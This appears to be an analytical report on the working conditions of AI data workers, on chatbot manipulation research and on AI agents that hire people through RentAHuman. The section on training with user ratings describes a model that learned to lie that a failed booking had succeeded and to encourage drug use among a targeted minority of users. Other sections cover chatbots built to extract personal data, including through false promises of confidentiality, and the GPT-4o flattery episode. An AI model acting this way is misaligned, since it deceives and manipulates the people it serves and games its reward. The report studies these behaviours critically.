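The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, worked with TechEquity to survey 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interview 15 of them. It published the results on 30 September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Respondents had answered posts on social media or heard about the survey through workers' networks. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so its percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The survey is better evidence of which problems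 exist than of how common each one is.

| Who | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time US employees, 2025 | $14.60 an hour | Median of what workers said they earned |
| US independent contractors, 2025 | $20.50 an hour | Median of what 21 workers said they earned |
| Full-time US employees, 2025 | $21 an hour | Median of what workers said they earned |
| Mercor contractors, August 2026 | About $133 a day | Average, from the company's total payments |
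| Software engineers, October 2026 | Up to $120 an hour | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physicists, October 2026 | $170 an hour | Advertised |
| Civil rights attorneys, October 2026 | Up to $400 an hour | Advertised |

Across the whole survey, the median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid time was 29 hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity use these medians to calculate annual pay of $22,620, which assumes paid work every week of the year. Their figures for contractors are less certain than the rest because the report gives contractors' share of the sample as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

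The hourly figures also leave out unpaid time. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% earned anything while they waited. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid averages $11.76 an hour. Of the 22 people who had calculated their own pay with waiting included, 73% believed they had at times earned less than the minimum wage.

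Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). That averages about $133 each, which could mean nearly nine hours at $15 or 20 minutes at $400. We can't work out anyone's hourly pay from this average, but it suggests that few of these contractors work full days at the advertised rates. A lawyer who spends three unpaid hours on training and tests, and then gets two hours of work at $400, has earned $160 an hour, which is excellent pay for an afternoon but doesn't amount to a salary.

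### Why people take the work

Good pay is one reason people do this work, at least for specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour and more. The workers it lists include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who want a second income. In WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, a researcher who surveyed more than 5,000 data workers on European platforms found that many were highly educated but struggled to get ordinary jobs, for instance because they were migrants or cared for relatives.

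For some people, flexible hours and remote work matter more than the pay rate. About a third of respondents to the American survey said they had a disability. One interviewee had left a campus job after catching COVID three times, each time with worse lasting symptoms. Another rated material at home while her daughter napped, because she couldn't afford childcare. Many respondents wanted to stay in data work if the pay and conditions improved, so abolishing it would not help them.

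Data companies have a reasonable case for hiring people by the project. A developer may need 50 physicists for two weeks and none the next month, and a company that had to employ them all year might not recruit them at all. A physicist with a university post may also not want a permanent job. These reasons justify short contracts but not unpaid waiting or training.

### Pressure on the job

Unpaid work often starts before the first task. In the survey, 53% said they were not paid for qualification tests, and 56% of contractors said they were not paid for training. One worker who had used several platforms, including Outlier, said that people can pass a test and then get no work. Someone who has put in ten unpaid hours also has a reason to accept poor terms on the next project, since leaving would mean starting again elsewhere.

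Projects can end or change at short notice. A GlobalLogic worker had learned to judge a model's accuracy and tone and enjoyed the work, but the company then switched her without warning to different tasks each day. An Outlier worker complained of being stuck on a project that had no tasks. Data companies can't promise that clients will keep buying, but they can give workers notice of changes. Google Help workers employed by Accenture won a union contract in 2024 that guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay.

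When tasks are scarce, workers have to be quick to get them. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said that workers left their computers on at night and started at 3 am if a good job appeared. The offer contains no threat, but anyone who sleeps through it loses the income, so workers are in effect on call without pay.

Time limits add pressure once a task has begun. According to a former Outlier worker, some tasks expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished got nothing. On another project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. A careful worker could lose two hours' pay because the model behaved well, even though that was a good result for the developer.

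The limits can also damage the data. A Telus worker described getting five minutes' pay to check whether a video broke YouTube's rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's own model, instead of researching it. The company gave this instruction itself, whereas requesters usually worry about workers secretly copying a chatbot's answers. Google may then be paying for ratings that repeat Gemini's mistakes.

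Losing an account stops all income at once. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went without pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months for "violating community guidelines", got what looked like an automated reply from support, and returned only because a manager who knew them intervened. Platforms say that explaining suspensions would help scammers. Scammers do exist, as the trade in accounts shows, but a platform could tell a worker which rule it thinks they broke without revealing how it found out. A suspension can also delay pay already earned. One worker said a colleague waited two years to recover almost $1,000 from a suspended account.

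Secrecy makes it harder for workers to refuse work for reasons of conscience. One worker who labelled satellite images on several platforms wondered what the images were for. The worker might be glad to help forecast crops but might want to stop if the images were used to choose military targets. A platform could keep its client's name secret and still disclose the general purpose, such as farming or defence. Non-disclosure agreements can also harm workers who leave, by preventing them from describing what they did on a CV.

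Workers can be pressured into signing consent forms for disturbing material even when signing is formally a choice. Seven in ten respondents said their employer had asked them to sign one. Most of them could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said that opting out might mean having no tasks. Signing shows that a person knew roughly what to expect, but it is weak evidence that they wanted to do the work, especially as 62% of respondents had no mental health support from their employer and only 1% had a time limit on such work.

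### The Outlier complaints

On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) says Outlier has more than 900,000 workers worldwide and accuses the company of making them undergo invasive face checks to earn money. Two complaints went to the data protection authority in Austria and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each concerns an individual worker, so they don't establish how many others had the same experience.

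The complaints make three allegations, which Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, sets out in detail:

- Outlier let advertising and analytics companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, receive data about people while they worked.
- It put workers through repeated biometric identity checks run by Persona, the company that also verifies ages for ChatGPT.
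- It failed to answer workers who asked for copies of their data, a right that the GDPR gives them.

The tracking claims rest partly on recordings of network traffic. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a recording from 22 May 2026 in which a Dutch worker's browser connected to trackers from LinkedIn, Google and five other services. The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that researchers found as many as 19 trackers and said someone could replay a work session from the activity records.

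Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. The company says it needs the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. It says it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. It also says that contributors on some projects turn on a separate screen-recording tool themselves.

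According to Popular AI, Scale AI's screen-monitoring notice of August 2026 allows the company to capture an image of a worker's screen about once a minute. These images may show private messages or other people's information, and the company normally deletes them after seven days. People who refuse monitoring can stay on Outlier, but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. According to its privacy policy, Outlier also shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

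The face checks are the easiest practice to defend. Unlike a single check at sign-up, repeated checks might stop someone in Spain from opening an account and handing it to a stranger, as a seller asked the AlgorithmWatch reporters to do. Honest workers benefit if fewer people compete with them under false names. But the checks should be no more frequent than preventing fraud requires, and the company should delete the scans as soon as it can. Outlier's policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a person's last contact with the platform.

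Sharing data with advertisers is much harder to defend, because Outlier can verify and pay workers without telling TikTok about their working day. The test of necessity implies that workers should be able to refuse the trackers and keep working.

Consent is also a weaker defence than Scale AI's public statement suggests. In its screen-monitoring notice, the company says that its legal basis for using that tool under the GDPR is legitimate interests, not consent. The GDPR requires more than legitimate interests for biometric identification, so companies often rely on explicit consent, but a worker who will lose income by refusing cannot easily consent freely.

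noyb has asked the four authorities to investigate and to consider fines. No regulator had ruled by early November 2026, and noyb has not said when it expects a decision. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no authority leads the case. Each of the four will have to handle it, and they could reach different conclusions.

### Employee or contractor

Many of these pressures would be illegal or more expensive if the workers were employees. Independent contractors in the United States generally have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. Platforms say that contractors are free to choose their hours and to work for competitors, and more than half of the survey's respondents had another job. But most respondents were employees, and they valued flexible hours too. An employer can let people choose when to work and still pay them for every hour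 they work.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses this dispute by presuming that people who work through a platform are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company can prove otherwise. It applies to online work as well as to deliveries and taxi rides. Outlier contributors choose their hours, which is evidence against control, but the company sets their rates, times their tasks, monitors some of their screens and can suspend them. National authorities and courts will have to decide how much weight to give each of these facts.

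Other parts of the directive cover all platform workers, including those who really are self-employed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive forbids platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of faces, but allows them to check that a worker's face matches the account holder's.

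Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints, only Italy had the new law in place by the deadline.

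The delay matters because a directive binds governments and usually gives workers no direct claim against a private company. A Dutch Outlier worker can already use the GDPR, but generally has to wait for a Dutch law before relying on the presumption of employment. The EU Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a different directive. Stawiska adds that unions fear some countries will use the new rules as a chance to weaken their existing laws.

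American data workers have also gone to court, arguing that companies wrongly treated them as contractors. Former Outlier workers sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025, and a worker sued the data company Surge AI there in May 2025. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that the person works free of its control, does something outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A company that sells training data will find it hard to show that producing it is outside its usual business.

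### Paid to train a replacement

In the American survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed the same of their own jobs. A Mercor worker in California was teaching a model to choose among job applicants as a recruiter would. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, felt safe at first because the AI tool couldn't check all 400 of her style rules, but then the company began cutting them to about 200. These beliefs don't show that the jobs will disappear, and another rater in the survey thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. But the worry is reasonable when a client is paying for a model that can do the worker's task.

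Suppose there are 100,000 housing lawyers, and a developer hires 100 of them for 50 hours each at $400 an hour. Each earns $20,000, for a total of $2 million. If the finished model lowers every housing lawyer's income by $1,000 a year, including the 99,900 whom the developer never asked, the profession loses $100 million a year.

A lawyer who turns down the job will probably not prevent this, because the developer can hire someone else. She gives up $20,000 and still loses $1,000 a year. So accepting makes sense even if she would pay to stop the whole project. Her consent is good evidence that the job leaves her better off than refusing would, but it doesn't show that she or her colleagues welcome the result.

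The best defence of the developer is that people have no general right to be free from competition. A lawyer who publishes a cheap guide to eviction law also takes work from her colleagues, and she doesn't need their permission. The benefit to tenants matters too. If they save $150 million a year on legal fees, they gain more than the lawyers lose, and some will get help they could never have afforded. Letting any profession veto a cheaper substitute would protect its members' incomes at the expense of everyone who needs the service.

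Still, the tenants' gain doesn't help a lawyer who can't pay her mortgage, and an overall gain doesn't settle who should bear the losses. Compensation is easier to justify than a veto, because it lets tenants keep the cheaper service. Taxes on the gains could fund it, and it could include retraining or income support. It would be unfair to expect the 100 lawyers to pay for it, since together they received only $2 million and couldn't have stopped the project on their own.

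A contractor's consent is not sufficient when the material belongs to someone else. OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors, through its training-data partner Handshake AI, to upload real files from their past and current jobs, including spreadsheets and code, according to RTÉ. A lawyer may sell her own knowledge of eviction law, but not a client's confidential letters, however well the developer pays. Removing names may not be enough if the details still identify the client or reveal a former employer's methods. Everyone with a claim to the files has to agree as well. If asking them is impractical, the contractor can write a realistic example instead.

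Professionals who negotiate together could get better terms, such as a share of later revenue or a fund for colleagues who lose work. Employees in the United States can do this through a union, but independent contractors who agree among themselves on a minimum price may break competition law. A lawyer's employment status affects her sick pay, and it can also determine whether she may join her colleagues in bargaining over a model that could replace them.

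## Manipulation through sympathy, reciprocity and repeated asking

A lawyer who writes a rubric for $400 an hour knows that a company wants her knowledge and what it will pay for it. Someone chatting with an assistant may reveal their age, their health problems and how they lost their job without noticing that anyone was collecting the answers. Nobody pays or threatens them. They respond to a sympathetic tone, a story that seems to call for one in return, or repeated questions. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving reasons, and it is hard to say which of these methods fit that definition.

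### Three definitions and three requests

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way to get people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. A good argument can do the same, so a definition must also distinguish manipulation from argument.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum add secrecy. On their account, a manipulator exploits weak points in someone's decision-making in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a lack of thought, counting influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Noggle adds trickery, which Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains as trying to get someone to break what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion, for instance by making them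 believe a falsehood or feel guilty when they've done nothing wrong. Klenk calls this the most influential account but rejects it.

Consider how the definitions apply to these requests:

- A careers chatbot tells a user that it too once lost a job and was ashamed to admit it, then asks what happened to them. It has never had a job, and its owner wants employment histories.
- A charity's chatbot describes a real family that has run out of food and says accurately what £5 would buy them.
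- An app asks for the third time to read a user's contacts, after the user has twice tapped "no".

| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Too little deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented story | Yes, if the user doesn't know why the chatbot tells it | Yes, because the designers know it is false | Often, since people tend to return a confidence out of habit |
| The true appeal | No, unless the charity secretly picked this family to suit this user | No, because sympathy fits the facts | Only if it leaves no room to think, for example with a countdown |
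| The third reminder | No | No, because it contains nothing false | Partly, because it adds no information and relies on fatigue |

The invented story looks manipulative on every definition. But if the company announces that its chatbot makes up stories to help people open up, the influence is no longer hidden and users no longer hold a false belief. The first two definitions then give little reason to object, even though the story may still get people to open up.

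A true appeal is rightly harder to condemn, because sympathy can be part of thinking clearly. Someone who feels nothing on hearing that a family has no food has understood less of the situation. But the charity can still manipulate people with true statements. Its software might choose this family because the user mentioned a hungry childhood an hour earlier, without the user knowing that this is why the appeal hurts so much. The charity could also mislead by leaving out that it has already raised enough to feed the family.

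None of the definitions deals well with the third reminder. It is open and truthful, and a user who gives in to stop the reminders has a sensible reason. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes continual nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk among tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation. An older version of the entry also lists doing someone a small favour first so that they feel obliged. *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis on these theories, discusses manipulation as pressure separately from manipulation as trickery or as bypassing reason. Nagging fits best under pressure, because each refusal uses up a little more of the user's patience.

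### What people told four kinds of chatbot

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of several ways to draw out personal details. The researchers paid 502 people $4 each to chat with one of twelve chatbots and fill in a survey. Each chatbot paired one of three language models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B) with one of four conversational styles. Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had designed some of the chatbots to collect personal information, and they could then withdraw their data.

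The researchers counted the details each person disclosed, using software that recognised 103 categories. They also checked what some participants had told the chatbots against the recruitment site's records, and confirmed 40 cases of false answers.

| Style | What the chatbot did | Details it drew out | How people rated it | Confirmed false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Chatted normally | Very few | Low risk, trusted | 3 |
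| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | The most | Riskier, less trusted | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | About as many as the direct style | Riskier, less trusted | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Helped, sympathised, told short stories of other people's experiences, promised confidentiality, and asked | Fewer than direct, more than harmless | About as trustworthy as the harmless style | 4 |

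More than 90% of the people who talked to a chatbot using one of the three data-collecting styles disclosed something personal. When the researchers instead offered a voluntary form before the chat, promising a more personalised conversation in return, 24% disclosed something. Only 6% answered every question on the form, while over 80% of the chatbot users responded to every request.

These percentages are less alarming than they look, because they count details as minor as a hobby, and the most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country. The form also asked its questions before people had a problem to discuss. The direct chatbots used no special technique to win people over, yet no other style collected more. Most of the gap between the form and the chatbots may come from the chatbots asking mid-conversation, when ignoring a question feels rude.

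The direct style put people on their guard. One participant "felt like I was being interrogated", and people expressed discomfort in about a third of these conversations. Some gave a false name and said so. Helping users first did little to improve matters, perhaps because more than half of the direct chatbots also answered users' questions before asking their own, without being told to.

With the reciprocal chatbots, people gave fewer details but seldom lied. Someone who wants usable data may prefer this. For example, a set of seven details with one false and a set of ten with four false each contain six true details, but the first set is much more reliable.

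The trust ratings are better evidence of manipulation than the number of details people gave. All three collecting styles had the same purpose, and a criminal could misuse the answers from any of them. People who talked to the direct chatbot saw more risk and protected themselves, while those who talked to the reciprocal one saw about as little risk as those who talked to the harmless one. The reciprocal style made the danger seem smaller without reducing it, which is manipulation under any of the three definitions.

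It is less clear which part of the manner did this. The reciprocal style combined sympathy, stories, reassurance and a promise of confidentiality, which would be a lie from a chatbot built to harvest data. That promise alone might account for much of the trust. A few people found the stories "inauthentic", but nobody complained about the supportive tone. The trial also covered a single conversation with models that are now old, and people may trust a university's chatbot more than a stranger's. Zhan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in trust between the reciprocal and harmless styles, though there could still be a small one.

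The largest model got the most information from people and often asked several questions at once. People were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier.

### Sympathy from a program

These methods can work even on people who believe that a chatbot has no feelings. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (October 2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most of them thought that an AI system can't share a person's emotions or really care. Yet almost all said they told it more when it seemed empathetic, and some had discussed grief or trauma. It was enough that the chatbot seemed to understand their situation, remembered what they had said before and responded without judging.

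Some people found it easier to confide in a chatbot because it had no feelings. One man said he wouldn't be embarrassed to tell a computer program something personal. A few people drew the riskier conclusion that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take more care of their data. A kind tone doesn't make that true, and if a company knows that users believe it, the company has a reason to correct them.

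Sympathy could also backfire. Some people felt manipulated and became less open when a chatbot failed at a task and then talked about their frustration instead of fixing the problem. They seem to have judged the chatbot's sympathy by whether it also helped them.

The interviews are limited because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, and relied on what they remembered sharing. But they are evidence that manipulation doesn't require secrecy, because these users knew that the warmth was programmed and it still made them less guarded.

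An invented life story can also work when people know it is invented. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed career worries with GPT-4o, and analyses the results for 170 of them. One group talked to a plain chatbot, and a second to a chatbot that made general remarks such as "I've felt that too". For the third group, the software created five fictional characters who had faced the same worry as the user, and the user picked one to talk to. A student anxious about getting into AI research might meet a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to find a research job.

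When the character revealed something personal, the user's next message was deeply personal 62% of the time, compared with 25% after the character's other messages. General remarks made no such difference (43% and 45%). So a story seems to prompt one in return only if it somewhat resembles the listener's own.

The comparison doesn't show that the character got users to disclose more in total. Users of the plain chatbot opened up after 38% of its messages, a higher rate than after the character's ordinary messages. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since the character may have told its most personal stories when a conversation had already turned personal. Oh and colleagues warn that in mental health or medical settings, a chatbot that feigns shared experience could win undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help.

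### Raising money for charity

The strongest evidence that AI can get people to give something up comes from fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the last one, participants received a £1 bonus, had a text conversation, and could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

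People who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded more people to donate and raised the average gift among donors. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and found no lasting effect from either kind of conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also reports that language models outperform humans at writing donation appeals at every level of personalisation it compared.

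None of this shows that the AI manipulated anyone. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is close to ideal honest persuasion. Donors also rated it more empathetic than the canvassers, but a good fundraiser can be both informative and kind. The canvassers used only text, so donors couldn't see or hear them, and the stakes were tiny.

The earlier experiments, on political opinions, are more worrying. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong. If the same holds for donations, a dishonest charity could raise as much with invented facts as with true ones, and donors would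 not notice.

Speed may matter even when every claim is true. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. By Sunstein's standard, an assistant that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may be manipulative because nobody can weigh them all. But making more claims may just mean that more people hear a fact that matters to them. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart, and they note that some of the AI's effect on opinions lasted for months, which is hard to reconcile with people merely agreeing in the moment.

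An experiment that measures only donations cannot separate manipulation from persuasion. Researchers could tell donors afterwards how the software had chosen its appeal and which claims were false, then let them take the money back. If hardly anyone did, that would suggest the appeal had given donors reasons they still accepted. This test would be more informative than the size of the donation, though people may be too embarrassed to reclaim a gift to hungry children.

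### Asking again

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for about a month with a companion chatbot called Day, without knowing that it had goals for each conversation. On some days it kept digging into one subject, and on others it kept changing the subject. The researchers then showed each person the psychological profile Day had built of them and the topics it had planned to explore, such as the roots of one user's feelings of guilt.

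Half the participants sometimes felt that the chatbot, Day, had an agenda of its own. One woman felt "pushed" by its constant questions and said it returned to the topic of law school after she had tried to move on. Another thought she had hurt Day's feelings and felt she had to make it up to the chatbot. Four participants liked Day's initiative, and one said it was better than most people at asking follow-up questions.

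Participants reacted differently to learning the goals. One woman saw Day as the "mastermind" of their conversations, while another participant compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without understanding it. Twelve wanted some control over the questioning, such as being able to tell Day not to dig when they were tired. The study is small, and its participants earned money for completing eight sessions, so they had a reason to keep answering that ordinary users lack.

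Someone who meant to reply but forgot will be glad of a first reminder. But if someone has clearly refused twice and nothing has changed, they haven't overlooked the request, and asking a third time disregards their answers.

It can also produce a misleading kind of consent. Suppose an app asks for access to users' contacts once a week, and each time 5% of those who haven't yet agreed say yes, because they are tired of the question or tap the wrong button. After 20 weeks, the share who have agreed is

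1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The company can report that nearly two thirds of its users consented, even though users have learned nothing new about the app. The app asks again after every refusal and stops permanently only when the user agrees. A setting that is on by default can get a similar result without asking.

### How ratings can teach a model to angle for approval

A company may train a manipulative assistant without intending to. Some developers train models on ordinary users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which are free and come from the people the assistant is meant to serve. The model's reward then depends on the user's approval. It can earn that approval by doing a better job or by influencing the user, and the training software rewards both in the same way.

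*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They had it talk to simulated users and repeatedly retrained it to produce more of the kinds of conversations those users liked.

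In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use, and only some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

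A company could easily miss this. Suppose that encouragement raises approval among the 2% from 30% to 90%. Approval across all users then rises by 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 percentage points, which looks like an ordinary small improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into training and using other models to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but filtering sometimes led the model to use subtler forms of manipulation.

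The researchers designed the simulated users so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings, and the model is tiny by current standards. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but gives little evidence of how often models learn the same behaviour from real users' ratings.

Better evidence on that came from a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Cao and colleagues quote the company's admission that the new version had unintentionally begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The update included several other changes, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

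The incentive that leads a model to flatter people could also shape how it asks for things. If people give higher ratings to conversations in which they confide, training will favour whatever gets them to confide, including sympathy and invented stories, even if nobody at the company wants the information. If the reward also counts how long people stay, the model may learn to end every answer with another question.

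The trickery account doesn't easily cover this possibility, because it depends on what the manipulator believes people ought to think or feel. The engineers may have no view on that, and the model probably doesn't either. Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone chooses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. This fits a company that trains a model on approval and never checks how the model gets it.

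### The objection that all friendly talk invites disclosure

Hairdressers, doctors and friends hear more from people because they are warm and talk about their own lives. If that is manipulation, so is most pleasant conversation, and an assistant could avoid it only by being cold. One woman Cao and colleagues interviewed had talked to a chatbot about her father's death over the past year. A brisk, neutral chatbot would have collected less information from her and would probably have helped her less.

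The objection is right that warmth isn't manipulative in itself, but the comparison with friends leaves out what they risk. When friends exchange secrets, each could repeat what the other said, so both have a reason to be careful. A chatbot with an invented past risks nothing by sharing it, so the user takes all the risk in what feels like an equal exchange.

Where the answers go also matters. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who had used companion apps such as Replika, and point out that users confide through the same channel the company uses to collect data. On social media, a friend and the platform are separate parties, so a user can trust one more than the other. One user found it easier to open up to Replika because "she's just a bot" and wouldn't judge. That may be true of the bot, but it isn't a reason to trust the company that stores the conversation. A hairdresser who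 passed every chat to an advertising agency would also be abusing clients' trust, even if the friendliness was sincere.

The people Chiu and Foote spoke to often protected themselves by holding back their deepest secrets or limiting identifying details, although many felt they had little control over what the company did with the rest. Respecting users as adults means letting them decide whether to confide in a chatbot, and a company can do that without hiding facts that would affect the decision.

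An assistant's requests are often more revealing than its tone. One participant in the trial by Zhan and colleagues wanted advice on changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age. Questions about skills would also have invited disclosure, but they would have helped the participant. Any amount of kindness is acceptable when an assistant asks such questions, provided it stays just as kind to someone who would rather not answer.

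Mixed motives make some cases hard to judge. A company may train an assistant to be sympathetic both because users benefit and because people who confide provide better training data. No single conversation will show which motive explains a question the assistant asks. The company could find out by training a second version that gains nothing when users confide in it, then comparing what the two versions ask.

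## AI agents that ask strangers for work or approval

When an AI agent emails a stranger or submits code to someone else's project, the stranger hasn't agreed to any terms, may gain nothing by answering, and often can't find out who set the agent running. A chatbot user, by contrast, started the conversation, wants something from it, usually knows which company runs the chatbot, and can close the window if they tire of its questions.

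An agent that counts only its operator's gains may send a stranger a request that takes half an hour to answer, even if the answer is worth only two cents to the operator.

### Errands for pay on RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder, Patricia Tani, launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). People who sign up have at least agreed to let agents approach them, and they expect pay.

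On RentAHuman, an agent can message someone whose profile suits a job, or post the job and choose among applicants. It does this through a software interface, so nobody has to operate the site for it. A third party holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) compares the site to services that sell solved CAPTCHAs, except that RentAHuman sells physical action. The jobs listed have included taking a photograph, tasting a food product and assessing the quality of a high school in Haiti, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

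WIRED's Reece Rogers tried the site for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and heard nothing back. Then an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. A human recruiter would probably have given up sooner, if only because writing the messages takes time.

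Sign-ups have far exceeded the available work. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and more than 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reported roughly 70 connected agents in the early days and one verified paid job, in which the head of an AI startup checked some files for access keys. In March, Artificial Studio (2026) summarised an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, whose reporter contacted hundreds of users. Some were desperate for work and had paid $10 a month for a "verification" that was supposed to show them to agents more often, but none had received a job.

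Liteplo's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Recurring revenue normally comes from subscriptions, and 2,000 people paying $10 a month would produce that amount. The company's early revenue may therefore have come mostly from people hoping for work, though it has not published a breakdown. These figures come from the site's first months, and the number of completed jobs may have grown since.

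### Who the employer is

An AI agent can't legally be anyone's employer, because it isn't a legal person and can't own money or be sued. The employer could instead be the operator, any business the operator works for, or the platform. Some forty years ago, according to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Workers on RentAHuman have similar trouble telling who, if anyone, is behind a job.

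*The AI Criminal Mastermind* analyzes the question using agency law, the rules about acting on someone else's behalf. On this view, the human user and the AI system might both count as agents who delegate tasks down a chain of command. A worker with a complaint could then trace the chain to whoever gave the first instruction, if the worker can identify that person.

A person hired for a single errand, such as delivering flowers, is probably an independent contractor with no employer. The case for employment is stronger if an agent directs the same person for weeks, sets the hours and checks on progress all day. But the EU's presumption of employment depends on whether the platform controls the work. RentAHuman could say that its customers' agents give the orders, and a customer could say that the agent gave them without being told to. Escrow protects the worker's pay during such a dispute,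 but it doesn't help a worker who gets hurt on the job.

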